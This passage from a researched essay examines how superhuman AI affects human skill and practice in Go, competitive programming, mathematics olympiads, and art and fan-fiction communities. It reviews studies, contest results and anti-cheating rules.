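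Soon after losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said that the match had shown a need to study Go more, but he retired three years later. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he explained in an interview (quoted by bq, 2024, in *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns*). In the MIT Technology Review feature, quoted on a chess forum by towforce (2026), Lee says that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. Measures of move quality don't capture this kind of loss. Professionals who quit because the game has lost its meaning disappear from the records, and those who remain are likely to be the ones who are comfortable using engines.

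Engines have also replaced some of the teaching that professionals gave one another. Players traditionally reviewed finished games together to discuss which moves had been mistakes. Shin Jin-seo says in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that this discussion became "almost meaningless" once an engine could show the winning chances after every move, and that engine training gives "limitless help". An engine is clearly better than a colleague at finding mistakes, but players in a joint review also practise explaining a plan, listening to the opponent's reasons and defending a judgement, which they can't do with an engine that only supplies numbers. The published game records cannot show whether professionals have become worse at explaining Go to other people, because nobody recorded the discussions.

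### Amateurs, clubs and newcomers

Professionals are an unusual group to study for skill loss. They were already highly skilled when they turned professional, they earn their living by competing without AI, and they would soon start losing if they relied too heavily on an engine. Amateurs who play for fun have less reason to work out why a move is good. The results from professionals are therefore good evidence that people can learn from superhuman engines, but we can't reliably predict from them how most people will use the engines.

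Amateurs may also need more help to learn from the same tool. A strong amateur commenting on the essayist Karlsson's website said engine analysis was very useful, but only for players already good enough to judge the answers and try out alternatives. This matches Choi and colleagues' explanation for why the best professionals adopted the new patterns most. A beginner who sees that a move lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 40% may not know which later move would have punished it.

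Beheim says that amateurs have noticeably improved since superhuman engines arrived, but the studies of move quality cover only professionals. Cerioli and colleagues included amateurs of many ranks, but all the games date from 2018 and 2019, so they cannot show how amateur play changed. Go servers hold millions of amateur games from before and after 2017. Researchers could use an engine to score the moves of people who played throughout that period, as they have done for professionals. They would also need to know who studied with an engine and find a way to exclude cheating.

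Move records do not show what happens in clubs. A newcomer often learns by losing to a stronger member who then goes through the game and points out two or three mistakes. If the stronger member instead goes home to review with KataGo, a free Go engine, that member may improve while the newcomer loses a teacher. KataGo could also help a newcomer learn in a town with no club. Finding out which happens more often would require membership figures, counts of the games that stronger players review for weaker ones, and records of how many beginners are still playing a year later.

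## Programming contests with and without AI

Competitive programmers leave records of both practice and competition, whereas researchers studying Go can see how professionals played but not how they studied. Codeforces stores every program its members submit, in practice and in contests, with the time and the judge's verdict. Researchers can therefore see how many attempts a member needed and how soon they tried again after failing. Some members also compete in supervised contests without AI.

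In a typical problem, contestants might have to write a program that finds the shortest route between two towns in a network of 200,000 roads within two seconds. Trying every route would take longer than anyone could wait, so they have to find a faster method, or algorithm, and then write it without errors. A solution that only looks right usually fails the judge's hidden tests.

### Supervised and online contests

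The IOI and the ICPC hold their finals in a hall, where supervisors can see what contestants use. The IOI has two contest days, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold. In 2025 contestants had six problems worth 100 points each and could earn partial credit for a program that handled only some of the cases (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). The 2026 IOI in Tashkent had 386 contestants from 97 countries (Euronews, *From code to reasoning*, 2026).

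At the ICPC finals, each team of three shares one computer for five hours. The 2025 finals had 12 problems, and a team got credit for a problem only if its program passed every test.

Most members of Codeforces and the Japanese site AtCoder compete from home. AtCoder runs algorithm contests, from beginner to expert level, in which a program is either right or wrong. It also runs heuristic contests on problems that nobody can solve perfectly, such as planning efficient delivery routes, and the best solution wins. The top competitors in each kind of contest meet in Japan for the World Tour Finals.

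### How AI overtook the best contestants

AI went from average to first place in programming contests in about two years. At the IOI in 2024, OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal. A year later, only five of the 330 contestants beat it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). At the ICPC finals in 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, said the models' first answer was right for 11 problems and the hardest took nine submissions.

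A human still won AtCoder's ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, when the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook an OpenAI model that had led earlier. In a later four-hour online contest, an agent built by Sakana AI beat all 804 human participants, using an algorithm that did better than the one the problem setters had in mind.

In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. For the heuristic division, the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people, but Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems for the algorithm division, worth 8,300 points in total. The AI solved all five, while the best of the 12 human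 finalists scored 4,300 points. No finalist solved either of the two hardest problems. The AI also struggled with them, and solved the first only after about three hours and several failed attempts.

The next month, a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems. The best contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. Ficek and colleagues gave the system the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants, but it worked differently from a person. In the general version of their method, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem and submits ten that differ from one another. It then uses the scores to write the next batch, for up to five rounds. On the IOI 2025 problems, one model scored 304 with single attempts and 502 with this method. A person can write only a few programs in a day and has to choose much more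 carefully which ideas to try.

Anyone who secretly uses a system this strong in an online contest can beat every honest member. Contest sites have mostly responded by banning AI during contests.

### Rules that sites can't fully enforce

Codeforces changed its rules on AI on 14 September 2024, soon after OpenAI released its o1 model. The Decoder reported that o1 had reached a rating of 1,807 in simulated Codeforces contests. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024), by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, lets contestants use AI to translate a problem, complete syntax or write routine code, such as code for reading input. They may not give AI any part of a problem to get a solution, or ask it why the judge rejected their program. Members can still use AI as they like when they practise.

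Mirzayanov planned to look for AI use the same way as ordinary copying. If two contestants submit matching code that was not on the internet before the contest, Codeforces treats this as evidence of cheating. The method can catch two people who paste in the same AI answer, but not someone who asks for a differently written version, or who takes only the idea from AI and writes the program themselves. Solutions to easy problems may be only ten lines long and look alike even when everyone is honest. In a reply below the announcement, apparently written by the organisers, they admit that they cannot strictly enforce all the rules online, and that they also can't tell whether someone is secretly getting ideas from a large team.

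Administrators also investigate individual members. In refusing to lift one ban, Codeforces administrators cited sudden changes in the member's code, three contests in a row that stood out from earlier results, and links to other accounts. *Enough Is Enough* (vn4k, 2026) argues that such investigations take time and depend heavily on reports from members, and proposes software to flag suspicious entries. *So many cheaters* (Ruzgar, 2026) describes full pages of entrants in a February 2026 contest whose code was all AI-written. This is one member's impression from reading the code, so it does not show how common cheating is.

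Undetected cheating lowers honest members' ratings. If 200 people using AI finish ahead of someone who would otherwise have come 1,000th, that person comes 1,200th and gets a worse rating change without having become worse at programming.

AtCoder first applied its AI rule only to beginner contests, because the organisers thought harder ones required more flexible thinking (AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI*). Although AI had not affected ratings much, they later extended the rule to some harder contests because many members were dissatisfied and enjoyed competing less (AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC*). They still planned to exempt the top-level contests and use only problems that AI could not solve. In October 2025 they extended the rule to those contests as well (AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, 2025).

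AtCoder now allows AI in all its algorithm contests only for translation, with a prompt that the site supplies. It bans AI code completion because the organisers could not draw a clear line between help with typing and help with thinking. Contestants must also avoid reading the AI summaries above search results, but they may use code that AI wrote for them before the contest started, according to AtCoder (2025). Like Codeforces, the site depends largely on its members' honesty.

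Heuristic contests allowed AI for longer. Contestants could ask it for ideas and code but could not have it repeatedly run and improve a program automatically. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) notes that by July 2026 some ordinary chat services were doing this without being asked, so contestants could break the rule without knowing it. The following month, AtCoder banned AI from its short heuristic contests, apart from translation and approved code completion. One reason was that people who paid for more expensive AI had a growing advantage.

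For its long heuristic contests, AtCoder plans one division without AI and another that assumes everyone uses it. It may eventually offer contestants an official AI service with a fixed amount of credit (AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026)). That would remove the advantage of paying more, but contestants would still compete partly on how well they direct AI, as players do in centaur chess.

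### AI-style practice on Codeforces

Yao used Codeforces records to test whether people who seem to practise with AI improve more slowly. The study followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025, including 2,480 who had reached the ICPC or IOI finals. The other 7,939 had all reached a rating of at least 1,400, so the study provides little evidence about beginners who give up early.

Codeforces does not record who uses AI. Yao therefore looked for three behaviours in practice:

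- solving more problems at the first attempt
- needing fewer attempts for each solved problem
- trying again less often within 30 minutes of a failure.

People who work alone usually submit a program, read the verdict, look for the error and try again. Someone who pastes in a program written by AI often succeeds at once, but if it fails, they may not be able to fix it quickly because they did not write it. Yao combined the three behaviours into a single score, where a higher score means more AI-style practice.

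Practice did shift in this direction among people who entered their first rated contest after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out in June 2021. Yao compared the change in their habits after ChatGPT's release with the change among people who had started by 2018. The newer users' share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more than the earlier group's. Their typical number of attempts, initially about 1.9, fell by 0.33 more.

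Yao then compared average ratings before and after ChatGPT's release for the 6,690 users who remained active. Among those who had not reached the ICPC or IOI finals, users with a score one standard deviation higher gained 18 fewer rating points on average, after adjusting for earlier ratings. This difference is small, about 6% of the average 300-point gain. By Elo's formula, an 18-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 50% to 52.6%. Among ICPC and IOI finalists, the gain was only about 4 points smaller, which could easily be due to chance.

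The difference was larger among people who had started more recently. The table converts Yao's estimates to rating points per standard deviation.

| First rated contest | Other users | ICPC and IOI finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −6 | −4 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −16 | 0 |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −34 | +20 |

The figure of +20 comes from only 260 people and is too imprecise to show that AI-style practice helped them.

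Yao measured how far the practice of 444 contestants in the 2023 to 2025 ICPC finals had moved towards the AI style since before ChatGPT. For contestants who had started after Copilot's release, teams tended to solve about 0.12 more problems per standard deviation of movement (p = 0.055), where the average was 4.8 problems. Contestants who had started by 2018 showed no such pattern, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

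Yao explains both results by selection. People who let AI replace their practice fail the supervised qualifying rounds, so most finalists use it to complement practice. On Codeforces as a whole, people with the same habits are more likely to have stopped practising for themselves.

### Reasons to doubt the pattern

This explanation depends on the three behaviours being signs of AI use. People might also solve more problems at the first attempt because they choose easier ones, test their programs more carefully or read published solutions first. Yao did rule out the possibility that the score just reflects skill. Before ChatGPT, stronger users solved slightly fewer problems at the first attempt, presumably because they tried harder ones. Improvement alone would also explain the shift in first-attempt successes only if a user had gained about 1,350 rating points.

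The timing does not fit AI well as an explanation. Practice habits did not change suddenly when Copilot or ChatGPT came out, and established users moved slightly away from the AI style just after ChatGPT's release. At the same stage of their careers, people who started between 2019 and Copilot's release and people who started later solved almost exactly the same share of problems on the first attempt. Newer users may therefore have practised differently for reasons that had little to do with AI.

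The shift was also largest on hard problems, which AI could rarely solve for most of this period. On the easiest problems, people who started after Copilot's release were no more likely to succeed at the first attempt than those who had started by 2018. The largest difference, 3.9 percentage points, was on problems rated between 2,000 and 2,399. People have more reason to ask for help with problems this hard, but even o1, in September 2024, had a rating of only 1,807.

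The finding that finalists' ratings did not suffer depends on whom Yao counted as active. Yao included only people with at least five practice submissions in each of two or more quarters after ChatGPT's release. This rule excluded 43% of the finalists and 34% of the others. When Yao included anyone who had practised at all in that period, finalists with more AI-style practice also gained less, by about 11 points on the same scale (p = 0.04). Even under the stricter rule, the data are compatible with anything from a 16-point smaller gain to a 9-point larger one, so finalists' gains may have been reduced by nearly as much as everyone else's.

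The difference between finalists and others was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It largely disappeared when Yao left quick retries out of the score (p = 0.45), although it grew among the newest users. Yao calls the result suggestive.

On Codeforces, the people who moved furthest towards AI-style practice did not fall behind the most, whether or not they had reached the finals. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that such practice slows learning. Yao replies that where both kinds of AI use are common, a move towards the AI style could reflect either one. But the same is true of a high score, which Yao treats as a sign of substitute use among people outside the finals. People with high scores may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

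Ratings also come from contests that people enter at home, so someone who practised with AI and then secretly used it in contests could gain rating points without learning anything. This would hide some of the harm. The ICPC results avoid this problem, but they come from a small sample. Only 67 of the contestants had started after Copilot's release, and the study left out more than half of recent ICPC contestants because they had practised too little on Codeforces in one period or the other. The estimate stayed positive in every check, but under looser activity rules it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31). The same analysis of IOI scores also gave a positive estimate, which was just as uncertain.

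### Selection or anticipation

Even if Yao is right about the two kinds of AI use, a supervised contest might only select people who would practise seriously anyway, or it might lead more people to do so. The finalists could look the same in both cases. Suppose 1,000 people take up programming with AI, and 300 of them would practise seriously with or without the contest. If the contest only selects people, its finalists come from those 300, and the other 700 learn no more than they would have without it. If people practise because they expect to compete without AI, the contest might raise the number who practise seriously from 300 to 500.

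There is some evidence for each explanation. Yao found that many finalists stopped practising regularly on Codeforces, probably because their contest years were over. This suggests that the contest had motivated some of their practice, though many would also have been graduating and starting jobs. However, many Chinese students let AI do their homework even though they faced entrance exams.

An experiment by Autor and colleagues, which Yao reviews, also suggests that earlier skill matters. After three months of drafting patents with AI, only senior lawyers did better than a control group on a task done without AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Some people may therefore need a good grounding in a subject before they can learn from AI-assisted work. If so, the people who did well in a supervised contest would mostly be those who already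 had that grounding.

The answer affects how schools and communities should use supervised tests. A 2026 MIT committee, also cited by Yao, suggests allowing unlimited AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment bans it. This protects learning only if students anticipate the test and practise for it. Otherwise, the problem will show up in the test, after the course is over.

Researchers could test whether contests build skill as well as identify it by studying a country or university that introduces a supervised qualifying round. They would compare newcomers there with newcomers elsewhere, starting from the announcement, and test everyone without AI, including those who never enter. If newcomers there practised more and scored higher than those elsewhere, the contest would be building skill.

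### One score for three people

The ICPC is the only one of these contests that also requires coordination. Team members have to decide who attempts which problem, when to give up on one and who uses the computer. They can also check one another's reasoning while a teammate types.

Small decisions affect the result. When teams solve the same number of problems, the one with less penalty time ranks higher. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest until the judge accepts it, plus 20 for every rejected attempt. Suppose that after an hour two members have each worked out a solution, one taking 10 minutes to type and the other 40. If the team types the short one first, it solves the problems at 70 and 110 minutes, for a total of 180. If it types the long one first, it solves them at 100 and 110 minutes, for a total of 210, which is 30 minutes more and a larger increase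 than a rejected attempt would add.

A team's score does not separate this skill from individual ability. Three people who can each solve five problems alone might solve only five together if they all have the same strengths, but nine or ten if their strengths differ and they divide the work well. A team that coordinates badly can also score well because of one outstanding member.

The team format makes Yao's ICPC result harder to interpret, because the result links one person's practice to a score that three people earned. In the teams where Yao could measure all three members, the score was more closely related to how far a contestant's teammates had moved towards AI-style practice than to the contestant's own move. These teams were a small and unusual part of the sample, so the pattern may not hold generally. But a contestant's higher score may partly reflect strong teammates or a good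 university training programme.

To study coordination, researchers could use members' individual results in supervised contests to predict how many problems a team should solve, then compare that with how many it does solve. If teams whose members mostly practised alone with AI solved fewer problems than predicted, while teams that practised together did not, that would suggest that the members who practised alone had improved individually but missed out on learning to work as a team. Researchers could not detect this from individual contests such as the IOI.

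### Mathematics tests in the hall and at home

Mathematics olympiads also have both supervised and unsupervised tests. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026), a high-school student in New York who knows many other contestants, writes that AI is now probably better than any person at olympiad problems, but that students' results in supervised tests have hardly changed. By contrast, students needed a perfect score to advance from Canada's Repêchage, a take-home test that can lead to a place on the national team. This had never happened before, and the organisers ended the test over concerns about cheating.

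The contrast is what one would expect if students used AI when unsupervised, although an unusually easy test could also have led to a perfect cutoff. The contrast is weaker evidence that their skills are intact. Bradford gives no scores for the supervised tests, and olympiads set new problems every year, so a modest change in ability would be hard to notice. Medal counts would not reveal it either, since the IOI, for example, gives gold to about a twelfth of its contestants regardless of how well they do overall.

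According to Bradford, many students turn to AI when they get stuck while preparing, partly because some old problems have no readily available solution. Bradford once spent about forty minutes solving a problem of their own, then gave it to GPT-6, which found a much cleaner solution in about three minutes. Students who solve a problem themselves before giving it to AI can compare the two solutions and still get the practice they need for a supervised test.

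Organisers can protect a test by holding it in a supervised room, but this requires venues and staff. A take-home test is cheaper and can reach students who live far from a test centre. Some of these students may lose their chance to qualify when organisers stop offering it.

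## Writing and art communities

People can reasonably disagree about how good a drawing or story is, whereas mathematics problems have right answers. Art and fan-fiction sites also do not rate their members' ability. Skill in these communities has at least three parts. Craft is control of the medium, such as drawing a convincing hand or writing dialogue that sounds like speech. Range is the ability to handle unfamiliar subjects and styles. Judgement is the ability to see what is wrong with a draft and fix it. Someone can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, an illustrator with excellent craft may draw the same face every time, and a good editor may write dull stories.

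Writing and art sites mostly record output and popularity, such as posts, views, likes and bookmarks. Before image generators, someone whose pictures became much more popular over five years had probably learned to draw better, but now they may only have started using a generator.

Readers' opinions are also a rough guide to craft. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that lay judges paid attention mainly to surface qualities such as flow and clarity. Many writers who learned that they had preferred an AI's text to a person's said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Their judgement may not have worsened, since the AI's text may have been better, but writers who distrust their own judgement may leave more decisions to the AI.

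### Artists who adopt image generators

In the best-known early study of a large art-sharing site, *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) followed about 53,000 artists, including 5,800 known to have adopted image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They compared changes in adopters' work with changes in other artists' work over the same period. Adopters posted about 7 extra works in the month they adopted the tools and 15 extra in the next. The increase later settled at about 25%, according to the Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*.

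Viewers also liked the new work more. Six months after artists adopted AI, 3% of views led to a favourite, up from 2%. The increase does not show that the artists had learned anything, because the generator was now doing the drawing. They may have become better at choosing subjects and discarding bad results, but the study did not test them without AI.

The subjects of AI adopters' pictures became more alike on average, although their most unusual subjects became more unusual. Their visual styles also became more alike on average, and their most unusual styles became less unusual. Adopters who explored newer subjects tended to receive more favourites, which suggests that choosing what to depict still matters when AI generates the picture.

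Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, looked more closely at new ideas, using works by 31,076 mostly amateur artists from August 2021 to December 2023. They described each picture's subject in words and mapped the descriptions so that similar subjects were close together. They drew a boundary around all the works and counted those at its corners as new ideas.

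AI users contributed more works with new ideas in total, but these made up a smaller share of what they posted. Suppose an artist used to post 100 pictures a year, 10 of them with new subjects, and now posts 150, 12 of them with new subjects. The site gains two more new ideas a year, while the artist's rate falls from 10% to 8%. The actual differences were much smaller. AI users contributed about 2.2% more new ideas than similar artists without AI, but would have contributed about 2.1% fewer if they had posted the same number of pictures. Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that working with AI made a given picture more likely to be original.

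The gains from AI went first to a few very productive people and then spread to others. Before image generators became available, the top tenth of the artists who later adopted AI produced nearly 35% of that group's new ideas. By the end of 2023, their share had fallen to about 23%, while the top tenth of artists who didn't use AI still produced more than 30% of their own group's new ideas. Artists who had previously explored least increased their output the most.

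More people were therefore contributing unusual subjects, but this is weak evidence of greater range, because someone can type "an octopus conducting an orchestra of teapots" without being able to draw it. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the measure also doesn't account for whether anyone thinks the idea is good.

Making art faster with AI does not always lead people to post much more of it. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) examined Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, from November 2022. AI users made each image much faster than human artists did, but the typical AI user had posted 5 works, compared with 4 for the typical human artist.

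### Artists who do not use AI

AI can affect practice even among artists who never use it. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv before and after October 2022, when the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at anime. It compares illustrators with comic artists, excluding the fewer than 0.5% of the site's existing artists who adopted AI. Early generators could not reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next, so AI images soon made up 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics.

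Relative to comic artists, illustrators who did not use AI posted 10.1% fewer works after the launch. The drop was larger among the most productive 1% and among those who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, where it reached 14.3%. Illustrations received fewer bookmarks, and artists cut back most if they drew characters from series that AI users had flooded with images. This pattern suggests they were responding to competition for attention, not only to a general dislike of AI.

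If these artists were also drawing less, they were losing practice. In the models of skill loss described earlier, only people who use AI or are tempted to use it lose practice. But these artists may have kept drawing and either stopped posting or posted elsewhere. Some may even have widened their range. The illustrators most exposed to competition from AI began drawing characters from more series, for example adding *Naruto* characters to their *Pokémon* ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a way of spreading risk.

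Other figures on whether artists are leaving are less informative. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) reports that uploads to one archive were rising overall but falling among artists active before January 2022. Any group of established artists shrinks over time as some quit, so the fall might have happened without AI. The art site DeviantArt, which many artists criticised for introducing its own image generator, denies an exodus. According to Tubefilter, the site's head said in January 2026 that it had nearly 110 million registered users, up from about 36 million when Wix acquired it. But that count includes people who stopped posting years ago.

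### Ideas, drafts and criticism

Experiments can show more precisely which part of the work AI takes over. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

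Stories by people who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people without AI. Usefulness meant roughly how suitable and publishable a story was. Before writing, everyone took a short creativity test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. People with low scores on this test gained most from AI, and their stories caught up with those of high scorers, who gained little.

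The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used a language model to convert each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to AI ideas raised this similarity by about a tenth of the range found among stories written without AI. Each writer has a reason to accept the help, but if everyone on a fan-fiction site did, readers would have less variety.

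The experiment collected only one story from each writer, so it cannot show whether the low scorers learned to come up with better ideas. They might have learned how to build a plot twist, or they might still have needed GPT-4 for their next story.

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, compared AI as a ghostwriter, which drafts the text, with AI as a sounding board, which comments on the person's own draft. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements, and the researchers counted the clicks each advertisement received on social media. The ghostwriter gave non-experts no significant benefit and made experts' advertisements worse, apparently because the experts stayed too close to the AI's draft. The sounding board improved non-experts' advertisements and made their content more like the experts'.

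AI that comments on a draft complements the writer's work, since the person still has to write and revise. This should also be better for learning than having AI do the writing, but click data cannot show whether a non-expert understood the criticism or only made the suggested changes.

In design, AI's effect depends on the stage at which people use it. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports separate experiments on brainstorming and on carrying out an idea. AI improved nearly everyone's work in brainstorming. When carrying out the design, novices still improved with AI, but experts did not improve significantly and took 57% longer than experts without it (InnovationMap, *Houston researcher examines how AI helps and hurts creativity*). Hou told the University of Houston that experts have their own ways of making a picture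 and can find revising AI's work burdensome (Keeya, *University of Houston Researcher Analyzes How Generative AI Impacts Creativity*).

The result that looks best for novices may be the most worrying for their skill, because they would learn to draw, arrange shapes and choose colours by carrying out a design, and AI can do most of that work for them. The experts who found the AI's picture awkward to revise had learned to make one themselves. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), an experiment comparing professional artists with laypeople, also concludes that artistic expertise helps people use image generators.

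A community may lose variety even if its members choose their own ideas. The art site Artbreeder runs daily "remix parties" in which people use AI to alter and combine one another's pictures, starting from a single image. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analysed 130,882 images from 368 parties. As a party went on, images became less novel and closer to the portrait style that dominates the site. More novel pictures received more likes, but people were no more likely to build on them.

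Everyone at these parties used AI, so the study cannot show whether people remixing by hand would converge less. They might well converge too, because when people in earlier experiments passed languages or songs along a chain without AI, the results also became simpler and more alike.

### Tests after the AI is gone

Nearly all the evidence on creative communities is about work that people made with AI, such as the favourites, clicks and readers' ratings it received. Only a few studies have tested people afterwards without AI, and most of those measured how well people came up with ideas, which is only one part of writing or drawing.

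The longest of these studies is *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Each day for a week, 61 students listed unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and solved a product-design problem. Half of them used ChatGPT from the second to the sixth day. On the sixth day, the ChatGPT group's lists of uses scored 39.8 for novelty, compared with 14.8 for students working alone. On the seventh day nobody had ChatGPT, and the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

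Students who had used ChatGPT did no worse than the others on day 7 or in a follow-up a month after the experiment, and a few of the small differences favoured them. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT limits people's creativity in the long run, but these results suggest that its benefit was temporary, not that ability declined. With only about 30 people in each group, though, the study had about a 50% chance of missing a true difference of half a standard deviation.

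The evidence that the answers became less varied is somewhat stronger. A month later, the former ChatGPT users' answers were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.33 for the other students. Before the experiment, average similarity had been almost the same in both groups. The former ChatGPT users may have remembered the same kinds of answers from ChatGPT. But the researchers compared answers in pairs, so each answer counts many times, and an ordinary statistical test would make the difference look more certain than it is.

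Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, had 36 people design advertisements once with AI and once without. After each 25-minute session, the participants took tests in which they listed unusual uses for objects and solved anagrams. AI made no overall difference to their scores. Clients and online volunteers rated the AI-assisted designs as more creative but no more useful, and clients criticised some of them as too busy. One short session could hardly have changed anyone's drawing ability, and neither test would have detected a change.

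*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which seeing lists of AI-generated ideas improved people's performance on creativity tests while they had the lists, but could make them worse at producing ideas alone later. Lira and colleagues found the opposite for cover letters, perhaps because remembering an example helps people write a letter but can make it harder to come up with an original idea.

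A better test would randomly give some members of a writing community an AI that drafts and others one that only comments, then follow them for at least a year. At the start and end, everyone would write a story without AI and revise the same flawed draft. Experienced editors who did not know which group a writer was in could then assess craft, range and judgement separately.

### Feedback and newcomers

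Fan-fiction writers learn partly by commenting on one another's drafts, and they make friends this way. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) cites interviews from 2023 suggesting why some writers ask AI instead. They may not want to burden another member, or may feel too self-conscious to show their work. A shy beginner could get useful criticism from AI that they would never have asked a person for. But other beginners may ask AI for advice they would otherwise have got from a member.

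Nobody seems to have measured how often writers get feedback from chatbots instead of each other. *Feedback Exchange and Online Affinity* (2022) could serve as a baseline. It reports interviews with 29 fan-fiction writers about feedback, conducted in January and February 2019, before chatbots could provide it. Repeating the interviews with writers of similar experience would show whether they now exchange fewer comments, although it could not prove that AI was the cause.

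Readers can also get stories from AI without going through a community. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), about half of the requests to AI for fiction were for fan fiction. Some of these people would otherwise have read a newcomer's story or written their own, but others may want a story so specific that nobody would have written it for them.

Some people credit AI with helping artists start or learn. *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (2023), a study of image generators in the games industry, quotes a description of them as "a powerful tool for new artists to figure out that they are artists". Creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) said AI could help people learn new skills faster but could also leave them with a shallower understanding of the creative process. Fu and colleagues cite studies in which junior designers worried about losing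 skills and having fewer chances to develop them. None of the studies checked these opinions against anyone's unaided work.

Ordinary image generators are poorly suited to teaching drawing because they produce a finished picture without showing how to draw it. *SakugaFlow* (Kawamura and Rekimoto, 2025) presents a tool that works in four stages (rough sketch, line art, colouring and finishing), with an AI adviser at each. Beginners can revise the picture at any point. This would be complement use if they redrew the stages themselves, but they could also let the tool do all four.

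The findings of interviews and surveys also depend heavily on who responds. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) interviewed queer artists, about half of them active in fan communities and a few involved in music or musical theatre. The researchers invited people with positive or negative views of AI, but mostly heard from critics, and the typical participant never used it. Such interviews can explain why artists refuse AI, but they provide little evidence of how it affects the skills of those who use it. AI may also affect skill by reducing writers' income, since those who have to take other work may have less time to practise. In *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a survey of 137 professional fiction writers, queer and disabled writers described AI as making already insecure careers worse.

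### Drawing live to prove skill

Chinese online groups where people commission anime-style pictures have invented their own test of what artists can do without AI. Members expect artists to draw by hand, and some accuse artists of secretly using AI. People can rarely settle these accusations by looking at the finished picture. In one experiment with 12,500 people, participants correctly distinguished AI images from real ones only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

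Someone who accuses an artist of using AI can challenge them to an *AI duidu*, a bet on a livestreamed drawing. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who had taken part as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries. The two sides agree on terms, and often each gives money to an intermediary. The artist then draws a new picture to the accuser's specifications. Eligible members vote on whether the artist could have made the disputed picture without AI, and the intermediary pays the winner. The payout may be two or three times the price of the original commission.

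The test is much better at showing whether someone can draw than whether they used AI. A skilled artist who used AI to save time could pass, while an honest one might fail because they are nervous or normally work over several days. Members also disagree about what counts as AI use, such as whether an artist may use it to find a pose.

None of the interviewees' completed cases ended in the artist's favour. This may mean that accusers are usually right, that the voting is unfair, or that artists who won were less willing to be interviewed. Only three of the 17 interviewees had been accused, and all were women aged 18 to 32 from one community. One of the three, an 18-year-old whose *duidu* was cancelled, later reported cyberbullying to the police.

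Knowing they may have to draw live gives artists in this community a reason to keep practising by hand, as contests without AI may do for programmers. It could also frighten off beginners, whose work is uneven and who may struggle to repeat their best drawing in front of an audience.

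## Teamwork and mutual help when AI joins a community

A livestreamed drawing can show what an artist can do without AI, but communities have no similar test of how well their members work together. People show coordination skill only when they interact, and a group's results, such as an ICPC team's score, also depend on its members' individual ability.

AI could reduce people's need to coordinate, their chances to practise coordinating, or their ability to do it. The need falls when one person with AI can finish a job that used to take two. People who work alone have no tasks to divide or disagreements to settle, so they get less practice. Their ability has declined if they coordinate worse the next time they have to work with others.

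People who need each other less don't necessarily practise less. Two friends who no longer need each other to build a small game might join ten other people to build a large one, and get more practice. Even people who do practise less might keep the skill for years.

To show that people have become worse at teamwork, researchers would have to watch them work together without AI. They could measure how well people anticipate a partner's actions, divide the work, catch each other's mistakes and pass on what others need to know. They would need a comparison group that had practised for just as long without AI. They would also have to test people with new partners, because a pair that works well together may just know each other's habits.

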